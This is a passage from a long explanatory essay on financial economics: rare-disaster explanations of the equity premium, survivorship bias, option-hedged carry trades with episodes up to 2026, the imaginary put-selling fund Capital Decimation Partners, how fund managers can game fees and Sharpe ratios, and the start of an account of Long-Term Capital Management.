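Barro's model assumes each collapse happens instantly, and this assumption strongly affects the pricing weights. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, a sudden 30 percent fall in consumption makes a dollar 4.2 times as valuable. If the same fall is spread over six years, consumption drops about 5.8 percent a year, and a dollar gains only about 27 percent in value each year. Share prices tend to crash at the start, when people are not yet much poorer. According to Nakamura and colleagues, Julliard and Ghosh (2010) used annual consumption data instead of the total fall and reached starkly different conclusions from Barro's.

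Nakamura and colleagues accepted that disasters are slow and that countries partly recover, but argued that Julliard and Ghosh had used too narrow a description of people's preferences. Their own model separates dislike of risk from willingness to move spending between years, so news that worse is coming can make a dollar more valuable immediately. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 6.4, it matches the observed premium. With the same settings, a model without disasters gives a tenth of that premium, and one with sudden, permanent disasters gives ten times as much. Economists who agree on the size of the collapses can therefore get premiums that differ tenfold, depending on how they treat timing and recovery.

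The reply also depends on people being quite willing to move spending between years, and economists disagree about whether they are. Some estimates put that willingness close to zero. Nakamura and colleagues defended a high value because, with a low one, share prices in their model jump at the start of a disaster as people rush to save, whereas in real disasters share prices usually crash.

### The market that survived

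Another explanation is that the high American return partly reflects which market economists study. America has a long, unbroken record because its market never failed. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, showed that studying only survivors creates a false link between risk and return. A volatile market needs more luck to survive than a calm one, so surviving volatile markets tend to have had unusually good returns.

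Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. American prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, faster than in any other country, while the median for the others was 0.8 percent. Over 75 years, $100 would have grown to about $2,350 at the American rate and about $182 at the median rate, not counting dividends. The median is rough, since *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, an NBER summary of an earlier version of the paper, put it at 1.5 percent.

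Survival alone is unlikely to account for the premium, though. If a failed market wipes out its shareholders, survivors earn 7 percent a year and the true average is 3 percent, then about 3.7 percent of markets must fail every year. At that rate, only about 3 percent would last ninety years. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, derived a general version of this relationship and concluded that a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of failure.

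Mehra and Prescott objected in their survey that bonds fail along with shares, so survival bias would raise the measured returns on both and leave the gap between them unchanged. In the 1920s, for example, French bondholders lost nearly 90 percent of their money to inflation. The objection is strong for wars and hyperinflations but weak for depressions, in which Barro found that bills did well while shares collapsed.

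### Interest rates as a check

If fear of disaster keeps safe interest rates low, rates should respond strongly when that fear changes. In Barro's model, a rise of 1 percentage point in the yearly chance of disaster lowers the expected return on bills by 5.3 points. Mehra and Prescott argued in their survey that fear of another depression was probably very high just after the Second World War and then faded. Under Rietz's theory, real interest rates should have risen significantly as it faded, and fear of nuclear war should also have moved them. Mehra and Prescott concluded that rates had not behaved this way.

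Their own 1985 figures are more favorable to Rietz. Safe debt returned −5.8 percent a year after inflation in 1939–48, −0.8 percent in the next decade and 1.1 percent in the one after that. But these are realized returns, and many lenders probably did not foresee the inflation of the 1940s. Barro counted low expected interest rates during major wars as evidence for the disaster theory. In the same model, however, a greater risk that inflation will erode the value of government debt pushes rates up. So rates could rise or fall when a war threatens, and neither would be strong evidence against the theory.

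Put options offer a more direct check, because buying puts on a share portfolio gives up the part of the premium that compensates for crash risk. The check is incomplete because a put that expires in a month offers little protection against a six-year decline.

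## The currency carry trade and the price of insurance against a crash

The currency carry trade suits the check with put options because it has a long record of steady profits and an active market in insurance against its losses. A carry trader borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. *Carry Trades and Currency Crashes* (Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen, 2008) gives an example from November 2007, when a trader could borrow yen at 0.87 percent a year and lend Australian dollars at 7.09 percent. The trader would earn the gap of about 6.2 percentage points if the exchange rate stayed the same for a year, but would lose money if the Australian dollar fell by more than about 6 percent against the yen.

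In theory, the high-interest currency should fall by just enough, on average, to cancel the gap in interest rates, but in practice it has not. Burnside and colleagues followed the trade in up to 20 currencies against the US dollar from February 1976 to July 2009, betting the same amount on each. The portfolio earned 4.8 percent a year with a standard deviation of 5.3 percent, a Sharpe ratio of 0.91. American shares earned 5.8 percent a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 15.6 percent, a Sharpe ratio of 0.37.

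Much of the steadiness came from holding many currencies, since the average Sharpe ratio for a single currency was only 0.44. The portfolio's worst monthly loss was 8.9 percent, in March 1991, while shares lost 23 percent in October 1987. In the financial crisis the portfolio fell 10.7 percent from its peak, compared with 51.6 percent for shares. Trading costs don't explain the profits either, because the portfolio's Sharpe ratio from 1997 to 2009 was 0.87 before costs and 0.69 after them.

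Burnside and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the carry trade's returns and the stock market, consumption growth or the other usual measures of risk, so its profits do not seem to be compensation for losses that come when people are already poor. A standard model of share returns predicted that the trade should earn 0.19 percent a year, but it earned 4.82 percent. They therefore asked whether an event missing from the record could explain the profits.

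### Capping the loss with an option

The method compares the ordinary carry trade with an insured version. Suppose a foreign currency trades at $1.00 and pays 0.5 percent a month more interest than the dollar. Its forward price for next month is then about $0.995, and a trader can do the carry trade by agreeing to buy one unit at that price. To insure the trade, the trader also buys a put with a strike of $1.00, which might cost 1.5 cents.

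| Price of the currency a month later | Profit without the put | Profit with the put |
|---|---|---|
| $1.03 | 3.5 cents | 2 cents |
| $1.00 | 0.5 cents | −1 cent |
| $0.97 | −2.5 cents | −1 cent |
| $0.70 | −29.5 cents | −1 cent |

The insured trader cannot lose more than one cent, however far the currency falls. Because the strike is close to today's price, the put also covers small, everyday falls. A trader who bets against a low-interest currency instead buys a call option, which protects against a rise by giving the right to buy at a fixed price.

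Burnside and colleagues had option prices for six currencies from early 1987 to April 2009. Over that period the unhedged trade earned 2.96 percent a year and the hedged one 1.58 percent, so the insurance cost a little under half of the profit. Hedging also made returns steadier, so the Sharpe ratios were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.45.

Hedging left a surprising amount of the carry trade's profit intact. If carry traders earn their money by bearing the risk of a crash, those who insure against it should earn very little.

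### Solving for the missing loss

Let p be the monthly probability of the peso event and W the pricing weight in that event relative to an ordinary month. Let G be the average monthly gain of the unhedged trade in ordinary months and L its loss in the event. Let H be the average monthly gain of the hedged trade in ordinary months and C its capped loss in the event.

The carry trade needs no money up front. If traders price it correctly, its gains and losses must therefore cancel out once each is multiplied by its probability and its pricing weight. This holds for both versions of the trade:

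(1 − p) × G = p × W × L

(1 − p) × H = p × W × C

Dividing the first equation by the second removes both p and W:

L = C × G / H

The monthly averages were 0.25 percent for the unhedged trade and 0.13 percent for the hedged one, and the capped loss was 1.05 percent. So

L = 0.0105 × 0.0025 / 0.0013 ≈ 0.0202,

or about 2 percent. Burnside and colleagues also adjusted the gains for ordinary risk, which raised the estimate to 2.2 percent, with a standard error of 0.6 points. That is a small loss. It is about 1.3 standard deviations below the trade's average month, and traders had lived through plenty of worse months in the sample.

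The formula shows why the loss cannot be large. If the loss in the missing event were 20 percent, the hedged trade should have earned only 0.25 × 1.05/20, or 0.013 percent a month. That is 0.16 percent a year, about a tenth of what it actually earned.

A small loss can justify a large average profit only if it comes at a terrible time. Finding the pricing weight requires a value for p, and Burnside and colleagues took 1.7 percent a year from the work of Nakamura and colleagues on consumption disasters. That is about 0.14 percent a month, or one event every 700 months. With the raw averages,

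W = (1 − p) × G / (p × L) = 0.9986 × 0.0025 / (0.0014 × 0.0202) ≈ 88.

Their risk-adjusted estimate was 92.9, which means that a dollar is worth about 93 times as much to investors in the missing event as in an ordinary month. Even a 2 percent loss in that event therefore hurts them badly.

At that probability, the chance of seeing no event in the 268 months of data is 68 percent. A higher probability implies a lower weight. If p is 1/268, the weight is about 35. A p of 1.11 percent a month matches the rule of three and leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing no event, and the weight is then about 12. In every case p times W is about 0.13, because we can estimate only the product from the data, as with the peso discount.

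The missing event would hardly change the trade's average profit. A 2.2 percent loss once in 700 months reduces the average by about 0.04 percentage points a year, compared with a profit of 2.96 percent. A clean record is therefore a good guide to what the trade earns on average, but not to how much its risk should worry an investor.

### Is a weight of 93 believable?

The weight has a standard error of 47.5, so it is barely two standard errors above zero. It is also extreme by the standards of the disaster literature. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, a dollar becomes 93 times as valuable only if consumption falls by 68 percent, which is worse than any of Barro's 60 collapses. A typical collapse of 29 percent gives a weight of about 3.9. To explain the carry trade's profits at that weight, the event would have to happen about once every 30 months, so it would almost certainly have appeared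 in the sample. Preferences like those in Nakamura and colleagues' model would narrow the gap.

A sceptic could object that some loss and some weight will always fit the returns, so Burnside and colleagues estimated the weight again from a different market. They compared an investor who borrows to buy the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, with one who also buys puts on the index. Between 1987 and 2009 the unhedged investor earned 6.87 percent a year and the hedged one lost 4.79 percent. The same equations gave a loss of 18.8 percent for shares in the missing event and a pricing weight of 67.6, which is not significantly different from the 92.9 estimated from the carry trade.

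The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second weight has a standard error of 54.8 and the two estimates could be very different and still pass the test. The estimate from shares also depends heavily on the adjustment for ordinary risk. Before the adjustment, the hedged investor lost 0.32 percent a month, and the formula would imply the absurd result that shares rise in the missing event. The adjustment turned that loss into a gain of 0.25 percent, with a standard error of 0.20. It also raised the unhedged gain from 0.68 to 1.82 percent a month, although allowing for ordinary risk would normally reduce the return on shares.

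The estimate of a small loss is more robust. Option prices from the bank J.P. Morgan for 1995 to 2009 gave losses of 3.9 percent with six currencies and 4.4 percent with ten, and weights of about 60. Trading costs lowered the hedged trade's profit from 1.58 to 1.21 percent a year, which by the same arithmetic raises the missing loss to only about 2.6 percent. The estimate also changes little if there are many possible missing events. As long as the worst losses tend to come at the worst times, the average loss can be no larger than the formula's answer, so very large losses can make up only a small share of the possibilities.

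### Insuring only against extreme falls

Jurek (2013), in *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades*, objected to the options that Burnside and colleagues chose. They used puts with strikes near the current exchange rate. These insure against ordinary falls as well as crashes, so their cost overstates what traders pay for crash protection. Burnside and colleagues had avoided options with more distant strikes because those trade rarely and are relatively expensive. They also hedged each currency against the US dollar. With that method, someone who borrows yen to lend Australian dollars pays twice for protection against movements in the US dollar, even though those movements may not affect the trade.

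Jurek insured the carry trade with put options on all 45 pairs of ten major currencies from 1999 to 2012, choosing puts with roughly a one-in-ten chance of paying out. The portfolio, weighted toward the currencies with the widest interest gaps, earned 5.58 percent a year without insurance and about 5.3 percent with it. By this measure, compensation for crash risk made up less than a tenth of the profit. With a generous allowance for trading costs, the share rose to between 22 and 31 percent. Jurek concluded that peso problems were unlikely to explain the carry trade's returns.

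This result fits Burnside and colleagues' numbers better than the conclusion suggests. At a typical volatility of 10 percent a year, Jurek's options start paying only after a currency has fallen about 4 percent in a month, so the insured trader would bear nearly all of a 2 percent loss and earn nearly all of the compensation for that risk. Both studies are evidence against a huge loss missing from the sample, but hedging with Jurek's options would not reveal a small one that comes at a terrible time.

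Insurance that lasts a month also does little against a slow slide. In 2008 Jurek's portfolio lost nearly 35 percent from peak to trough, and so did the insured version. Each month's strikes depended on expected volatility, so they moved further from the forward price as the danger grew. When Jurek kept the strikes 3.5 percent from the forward price, the cost of crash insurance rose to about 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points a year, or more than a quarter of the profit. Jurek found this version less convincing because it counts ordinary volatility as crash risk, but it would matter more to an investor who wants to limit losses in dollars.

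Other choices of method also change the estimate. In an earlier draft covering 1990 to 2008, Jurek found that insured returns were statistically indistinguishable from zero when the portfolio had no net exposure to the dollar. Farhi, Fraiberger and colleagues also used option prices in *Crash Risk in Currency Markets* (2009). Jurek reported their later estimate that disaster risk explains 46 percent of the profit between 1996 and 2011, and he traced much of the difference to their use of dollar options and equal bets on each currency.

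Jurek found that currency crash insurance was cheap compared with similar insurance on shares, but not compared with how much currencies moved. The carry trade's returns moved with those of a strategy that sells puts on the S&P 500, and after allowing for that link there was no unexplained profit. This seems to contradict the finding that the trade is unrelated to the stock market, but Burnside and colleagues had warned that the link might be close to zero most of the time and strong in rare bad months, in which case their sample could be too short to reveal it.

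Jurek also found that after the carry trade had done well, the risk of a crash tended to rise while the price of insuring against one fell.

### Crashes caused by the traders themselves

Brunnermeier and colleagues studied past crashes and found that currencies with high interest rates are more prone to sudden falls, a pattern they summed up as "up by the stairs and down by the elevator".

In their explanation, lenders demand more margin, the collateral a trader must put up, when markets become volatile. Traders who can't provide it have to close their positions by selling the high-interest currency and buying back the low-interest one. These trades move the exchange rate against everyone else in the carry trade, which forces more traders to sell. Quiet years encourage larger positions, so a clean record can make the next crash worse.

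It also suggests how a dollar could become very valuable without a depression. Traders facing margin calls will accept poor prices for anything they can sell today. If such traders set currency prices, a high pricing weight could reflect their shortage of cash more than a collapse in everyone's consumption.

### The Swiss franc in January 2015

In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised not to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. Swiss interest rates were close to zero, so the franc was a popular currency to borrow, and the promise seemed to remove most of the risk. The bank kept it for 40 months, then dropped it without warning on 15 January 2015. Within a day or so a euro bought roughly one franc. People who had borrowed francs to hold euros lost about a sixth of the value of their positions, after earning only a small interest gap for most of the period. Many customers of retail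 currency brokers lost more than they had deposited, and FXCM, one of the largest brokers, needed a $300 million loan to survive.

This looks much more like Mexico in 1976 than like the event Burnside and colleagues inferred. The loss was large, but shares outside Switzerland did not crash, and a dollar was worth about as much to most investors as it had been the day before. A trader with equal bets on six currencies, one of them against the franc, would have lost about 2.8 percent on the franc. That is close to their estimate of the missing loss, but the franc loss did not carry the high pricing weight they inferred. Spreading bets protects well against one central bank breaking a promise, but much less well against a general shortage of cash.

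### The yen in August 2024

The yen's rise in August 2024 came closer to the predicted combination. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), puts the yen carry trade at very roughly ¥40 trillion ($250 billion) beforehand. The Bank of Japan had just raised interest rates when a mildly disappointing US jobs report came out on 2 August. The following Monday, Japan's TOPIX share index fell 12 percent, and the VIX, a measure of the volatility that option traders expect in American shares, briefly rose above 60.

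Margin calls then spread the selling. Japan's clearing house, which guarantees trades, raised margins by 60 to 80 percent on bets that share indices would rise. Bitcoin and Ether lost as much as 20 percent, and Aquilina and colleagues took this as a sign that small investors were selling unrelated assets to raise cash. The Mexican peso fell furthest among the high-interest currencies.

So carry traders lost money just when many of them badly needed it. The losses were moderate, as the hedged-return method predicts, and Aquilina and colleagues judged that the currency movements were not outsized compared with earlier carry crashes. The shortage of cash was also brief. By Friday the S&P 500 had recovered everything it had lost since Monday. A few days of margin calls may have made a dollar unusually valuable to some traders, but investors in general were far from valuing it 93 times as much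 as usual.

### The carry trade in 2026

In late July 2026 Japan and the United States bought yen together, after the currency had fallen to its weakest level since 1986. That hurt people who had borrowed yen, but an index of carry trades in emerging-market currencies fell by only about 1 percent, compared with 4 percent in August 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Carry Trade Is Powering On as Investors Sidestep Yen’s Gains*. Traders had begun to borrow euros and Swiss francs as well, so fewer of them had to buy back yen at the same time.

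In the autumn, a larger shock hit the Brazilian real, which carry traders had favored for Brazil's double-digit interest rates. The real fell 8 percent in a day, its biggest drop in more than two decades, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva unexpectedly won the runoff election, according to NDTV Profit's *Cracks In AI Stocks Sink The Once Reliable Carry Trade* (2026). Even so, a broad index of carry trades was up 6.8 percent for the year in late November, when it was heading for a monthly loss of 0.9 percent, its first of 2026.

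American technology shares were falling sharply in the same weeks. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 lost 5.5 percent, but the yen rose by at most 0.6 percent against the dollar, according to Mint's *Yen Rises on Haven Demand as CIBC, Nomura See Room for More*. A fall in shares is evidently not enough by itself to set off a rush out of the carry trade.

If none of these episodes counts as the missing event, the record that began in 1987 now covers nearly 480 months without it. If the event happens once every 700 months on average, the chance of going that long without one is about 51 percent.

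## Capital Decimation Partners: a record built by selling put options

Anyone can look up the interest rates and option prices behind a carry trade, but hedge fund investors often get only monthly returns. Lo published the monthly returns of an imaginary fund called Capital Decimation Partners (CDP) from January 1992 to December 1999, based on real market prices.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | CDP | S&P 500 |
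|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $100 | $2,721 | $367 |

The last row of Lo's table lists total returns of 2,721 and 367 percent. Compounding the yearly returns shows that these are final values as percentages of the starting investment, so the gains were 2,621 and 267 percent, or about 51 and 18 percent a year.

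CDP made money in every calendar year and beat the index in every year except 1995. Its worst stretch followed Russia's debt default in 1998, when it lost 18.3 percent in August and 16.2 percent in September. It then gained 27.0 percent in October and 22.8 percent in November, and finished the year up 87.3 percent. In a note, Lo invited readers to study the monthly returns and ask themselves whether they would invest.

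### The strategy and its first trade

CDP's whole strategy was to sell, each month, put options on the S&P 500 with no more than three months to run and strikes about 7 percent below the market. Lo thought few investors would pay hedge fund fees for this strategy if they knew what it was.

The fund sold as many puts as its margin allowed. For each contract, Lo set the margin at 100 times the following sum: 15 percent of the index, minus the price of the put, minus the distance from the index down to the strike. On 20 December 1991 the index stood at 387.04, and a put with a strike of 360 cost 4.625, so the margin was

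100 × (0.15 × 387.04 − 4.625 − 27.04) = $2,639.

The fund kept $1.66 of capital for every dollar of margin, so its starting capital of $10 million supported about 2,300 puts. Each put covers 100 times the index, so the fund was insuring $83 million of shares. At a price of 4.625, it collected 2,300 × 100 × 4.625, or $1.06 million, for three months of insurance. By mid-January the index had risen to 418.86 and the price of the put had dropped to 1.125, which gave the fund a first-month profit of $805,000, or 8.1 percent.

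If the index had suddenly fallen by 20 percent instead, to 309.63, the fund would have lost

2,300 × 100 × (360 − 309.63) − $1.06 million ≈ $10.5 million,

which is more than all its capital. Even this is too low, because it counts only what the puts would pay if they expired that day. After a crash, buyers pay a lot extra for a put with weeks left to run, and the fund would have to pay that price to get out.

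On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20 percent, and American shares lost 23 percent over that month. A 23 percent fall would have cost the fund $13.2 million on its first trade. Lo's sample starts a little over four years after that crash, and the largest monthly fall in shares it includes is 8.9 percent.

The record alone cannot show that CDP was a better investment than the index. If CDP could only end at $2,721 or lose everything in a crash along the way, a 13.5 percent chance of survival (367/2,721) would make its average result equal to the index's $367. That corresponds to a 2.1 percent risk of ruin each month, or about one ruin every four years. By the rule of three, 96 months without a ruin are consistent with a risk of up to 3.1 percent a month.

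Crashes like that of 1987 have happened much less often than once every four years, so selling these puts probably did pay well on average. Santa-Clara and Saretto (2009), in *Option strategies*, called such trades good deals but found them hard to exploit, because margin requirements limit the size of the bet and force sellers to close positions at a loss. CDP's accounts contain a small example. In October 1992 the index fell 2.6 percent, and the margin on 2,370 puts rose from $8.3 million to $10.2 million. The fund could cover only $8.1 million, so it bought back 497 puts at 7, having sold them at 5.375, and lost about $81,000. Those puts expired worthless in December.

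The accounts for 1992 also contain an error, which a reader of the economics blog Econbrowser spotted. They show a profit of $1.87 million on the first trade, although the fund received only $1.06 million for the puts. Correcting this and a smaller error in the other direction lowers the return for 1992 from 46.9 percent to roughly 39 percent, but the record would still have impressed most investors.

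### The same bet made with shares

An investor who saw 2,300 sold puts in CDP's accounts could run a stress test, a calculation of what current positions would lose in a specified extreme scenario. A 20 percent fall in the index would show the $10.5 million loss at once. To show that this check can fail, Lo invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which owns only shares that it buys with borrowed money. He listed its weekly holdings in one company, XYZ, out of the 500 it trades. Four of those weeks were:

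| Week | Share price | Shares held |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40.25 | 5,850 |
| 3 | $36.50 | 33,013 |
| 6 | $37.00 | 24,320 |
| 7 | $39.875 | 5,843 |

These trades look like the work of a good manager who buys when the price dips and sells when it recovers. They made about $61,000 after interest, even though XYZ ended week 7 about 1 percent lower than in week 2.

The fund is following a rule that copies the sale of a two-year put on 10 million XYZ shares with a strike of $25. Someone who has sold a put gains when the share price rises and loses when it falls, much like someone who owns a small number of shares. That number grows as the price drops toward the strike and the put becomes more likely to pay out. If the fund always holds that number of shares, it has nearly the same gains and losses as the seller of the put. Traders call this delta hedging. Lo expected the second fund's record to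 be even more impressive than the first's, because 500 puts on separate companies are worth more than one put on the index.

At the start, with XYZ at $40, the rule calls for 7,057 shares worth $282,000. If the price fell below $25 near the end of the two years, the rule would call for close to 10 million shares, worth almost $250 million, which the fund would have bought as the price dropped. At a final price of $20, the seller of the put would owe $50 million.

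A stress test with a 20 percent fall in XYZ would give a loss of only $56,000. That figure would be correct for an overnight fall, because the fund would own only 7,057 shares at the time. In that respect this fund is safer than one that has actually sold the put. The danger is a long decline, during which the fund keeps borrowing to buy more shares. Someone who does not know the rule could not see that danger even from a full list of positions.

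Lo concluded that investors may be unable to judge a fund's risk even when they can see every position. He also noted that managers do not want to reveal their positions and that investors rarely have time to interpret them. He therefore wanted managers to report a small set of risk figures instead. For a fund like Capital Decimation Partners, those figures would have to account for the trades the manager plans to make after prices move.

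### Copying any record without skill

CDP's record depended on the option prices of one decade, unlike the strategy Foster and Young described, in which an unskilled manager sells options to match a skilled manager's returns.

Suppose the target is to beat the safe rate by 10 percent in a year. The unskilled manager starts with $100 and sells options that each pay $1 if the stock market is below a certain level on a certain day. The manager picks the level at which one of these options costs 9.09 cents, and sells 110 of them. This brings in $10, so the fund has $110, exactly enough to pay every buyer if the market ends below that level. If it doesn't, the fund keeps the $110 and has hit its target.

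If the price is fair, the fund survives the year with a probability of 1/1.1, or 90.9 percent. The manager's real chances are usually better, because buyers tend to pay more than the average payout for insurance against a fall. At fair prices the chance of five good years in a row is

1/1.1⁵ ≈ 62 percent.

After five years, $100 has become either $161 or nothing, and the average is still $100. An investor who believed that one manager in five was skilled, and that the rest were using this trick, should raise the estimated chance that a manager is skilled from 20 percent to only 29 percent after five perfect years.

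The options can expire on the day the manager sells them, so the fund can hold safe bonds for the rest of the year, and a year-end list of its positions would show only bonds. The trick also works on top of a share index, with options that pay out in shares. To match CDP, which turned $100 into $2,721 over eight years while the index turned it into $367, a manager would have to beat the index by a factor of 7.4. The chance of success would be at least 1/7.4, or 13.5 percent. If 100 managers with no skill had tried this in 1992, about 13 or 14 would have succeeded.

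### Why changing the fees does not help

The usual fee is 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of gains. On a fund of $100 million with a safe rate of zero, the manager earns $4.2 million in the first year if the fund gains 10 percent. Over five years, a manager who uses the trick can expect to earn about $17.7 million, three-quarters of what a skilled manager would earn for the same record. Because the bet makes nothing on average, the fees come entirely out of the investors' capital, and they can expect to have $82.3 million left.

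Such a bonus pays the manager for gains and takes nothing back for losses. Chondrogiannis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* that these bonuses create a conflict between managers and investors when prices can jump.

A common safeguard is the high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak. It makes no difference here, because the fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

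Investors could also hold back the bonus until the fund closes. In Foster and Young's example of a $100 million fund run for ten years with a safe rate of 5 percent, the fund has a 38.6 percent chance of surviving. If it does, it grows to $352 million and the manager's bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young call $43.3 million the expected bonus, but the average is about $16.7 million once the chance of collapse is included, or about $10 million in today's money. Bonuses paid every year would be worth about $15 million on the same basis, so delaying the bonus reduces the manager's reward but does not eliminate it. The manager also collects a 2 percent fee each year.

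Requiring managers to put their own money into the fund does not deter them either. A fairly priced bet leaves the average value of that money unchanged, and they still earn fees on other investors' money. They could also offset the risk to their own share with the opposite trade in a private account.

Fines are the most promising remedy in theory. Suppose a manager must leave a deposit D with the investors and loses it if the fund collapses. Let X be the multiple that the fund reaches if all goes well, 1.61 after five years at 10 percent, and let F be the manager's total fee. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and gained D × (X − 1), so the job is worth taking only if

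F > D × (X − 1).

An unskilled manager collects F with probability 1/X and loses D otherwise, so the job is worth taking if

F/X > D × (1 − 1/X).

Multiplying both sides by X gives the first condition. With a deposit of $20 million, both managers want a fee of at least $12.2 million. Any fine large enough to keep out the unskilled manager therefore keeps out the skilled one too.

The argument assumes that managers care only about their average earnings, but real managers may also fear ruin or disgrace. Foster and Young replied that a cautious manager can start several funds under different names, each with its own independent bet, and earn close to the average. They accepted that an auditor might see through the simple version of the trick, but said a manager could easily disguise it.

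The proof covers only pay that depends on returns, so investors can still learn something by examining how a manager trades. The second CDP fund shows why investors need to see the strategy as well as the positions.

### How managers inflate the Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio, like fees, is a poor way to separate good managers from bad ones. Besides selling puts, a manager can raise it by smoothing returns, for example by reporting a gain of 3 percent and a loss of 1 percent as two gains of 1 percent. This is easiest with assets that rarely trade, because the manager has to estimate their value. After a lucky start to the year, a manager can also move everything into safe debt, which keeps the gain and lowers the standard deviation of returns.

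The Sharpe ratio can mislead investors even when the crash is in the data. Suppose CDP's record ran for one more month, in which shares fell 23 percent and the fund lost everything. With a safe rate of 0.4 percent a month, CDP's ratio would drop from 1.94 to about 0.65, but the S&P 500's would drop to about 0.6. The bankrupt fund would still rank slightly above the index, because the formula counts a total loss as one bad month out of 97, even though no later gain could make up for it.

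Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, who had criticized the ratio in 2002, proposed a replacement in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007):

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ) × Δt) × ln[ (1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ) ]

Here rₜ is the fund's return in month t, fₜ is the safe return, T is the number of months, Σ sums over the months, Δt is the length of a month in years, or 1/12, and ρ is the investor's risk aversion. The result, Θ, is the certain yearly return above the safe rate that such an investor would value as much as the fund. Maillard (2017) notes in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* that Morningstar, which rates funds, uses a very similar measure with ρ set to 3.

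With ρ at 3 and a safe rate of zero, a 1 percent gain adds 1/1.01², or 0.98, to the sum. A 60 percent loss adds 1/0.4², or 6.25. A total loss adds an infinite amount, which makes the score minus infinity, so a bankrupt fund ranks last no matter how much it earned before.

Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, described the properties that protect the measure from manipulation. It counts each month separately, so a manager cannot raise the score by changing the level of risk after a lucky start. It also penalizes risk, so borrowing to make a bigger bet does not raise the score by itself. Smoothing returns can raise the score slightly, although Rácz wrote that it cannot. With ρ at 3, alternating monthly gains of 3 percent and losses of 1 percent score 11.2 percent a year, while steady monthly gains of 1 percent score 11.9. The same smoothing would raise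 the Sharpe ratio from 1.7 to infinity.

### What the better measure cannot see

The measure is manipulation-proof only on average. A manager with no special information cannot raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, because very low scores in crashes offset the high ones in calm periods. But an investor sees only one record, and if it contains no crash, the put seller gets the high score.

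With ρ at 3, the strategy that gains 1 percent with a probability of 98 percent and otherwise loses 60 percent scores 11.9 percent a year on a record with no losses, but minus 49 percent with the true odds. CDP also scores very well over its 96 months, at about 33 percent a year compared with about 10 percent for the S&P 500, using a safe rate of 0.4 percent a month for both.

The penalty can also be small when some of the tail risk is visible. Maillard measured it using simulated returns with a standard deviation of 6 percent a month, typical of a portfolio of shares. With ρ at 3, volatility of that size lowers the score by about 6.5 points a year. Adding moderate skewness toward losses (−1) increases this penalty by only 3 percent, or about 0.2 points. The effect of skewness grows with volatility and risk aversion.

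Rácz also described the doubt ratio, which other researchers built from the same measure in 2010 to catch suspicious records. It estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to hold the fund without borrowing to buy more of it. The ratio is roughly twice the average monthly return above the safe rate, divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation), plus 1. A value above 150 is a warning sign. The researchers found 34 such funds among 1,710, and 80 percent of those also looked suspicious on five other tests.

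This test works well on very smooth records. If the safe rate is zero, a fund that gains an average of 1 percent a month with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point has a doubt ratio of about 200. CDP's monthly returns vary much more, so its ratio is only about 20. The S&P 500's ratio over the same years is about 16, and the test would flag neither.

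## Long-Term Capital Management, 1994–1998

Unlike Capital Decimation Partners, which existed only on paper, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a real hedge fund. John Meriwether, who had led a celebrated bond-trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, opened it in February 1994 with $1.3 billion. His partners included several former Salomon traders, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* (Edwards, 1999) reports returns after fees of 19.9 percent for the rest of 1994, 42.8 percent in 1995, 40.8 percent in 1996 and 17.1 percent in 1997. At those rates, $100 invested at the start had grown to about $282 by the end of 1997.

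The fund then lost about nine-tenths of its capital in nine months. It had sold some options, but most of its trades carried no obvious crash risk, and many would have made money for an investor able to hold them longer. LTCM is therefore harder to classify than a fund that simply sells puts, and people still disagree over whether it was selling tail risk or was the victim of a run.

### How a convergence trade works

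LTCM's main business was the convergence trade, a bet that the prices of two similar assets will move closer together. *Long-term Capital Management (LTCM)* (2009), a blog post about a lecture by the LTCM partner Eric Rosenfeld, gives the example of a 29-year government bond that yields 5.62 percent while a 30-year bond yields 5.50 percent. The two bonds are equally safe, but traders pay extra for the 30-year bond because it is the newest and so the easiest to buy and sell. It loses that advantage once the government issues the next one.

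Suppose a trader buys $1 billion of the 29-year bond and sells short $1 billion of the 30-year bond, which means selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later. If all interest rates rise, the loss on the 29-year bond and the gain on the short position roughly cancel, so the trade's profit depends on the gap between the two yields. The price of a bond this long changes by about 14.4 percent for each percentage point of yield, so the trade makes or loses about $1.4 million for each hundredth of a percentage point that the gap changes.

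| Gap moves from 0.12 points to | Profit | Return with no borrowing | Return on $40 million of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $17 million | 1.7% | 43% |
| 0.06 | $9 million | 0.9% | 22% |
| 0.24 | −$17 million | −1.7% | −43% |
| 0.40 | −$40 million | −4.0% | −100% |

Without borrowing, a trader who was exactly right would earn very little. But lenders typically financed about 98 percent of the price of a US government bond and held the bond as collateral, so a trader could run the position with $40 million, a leverage of 25.

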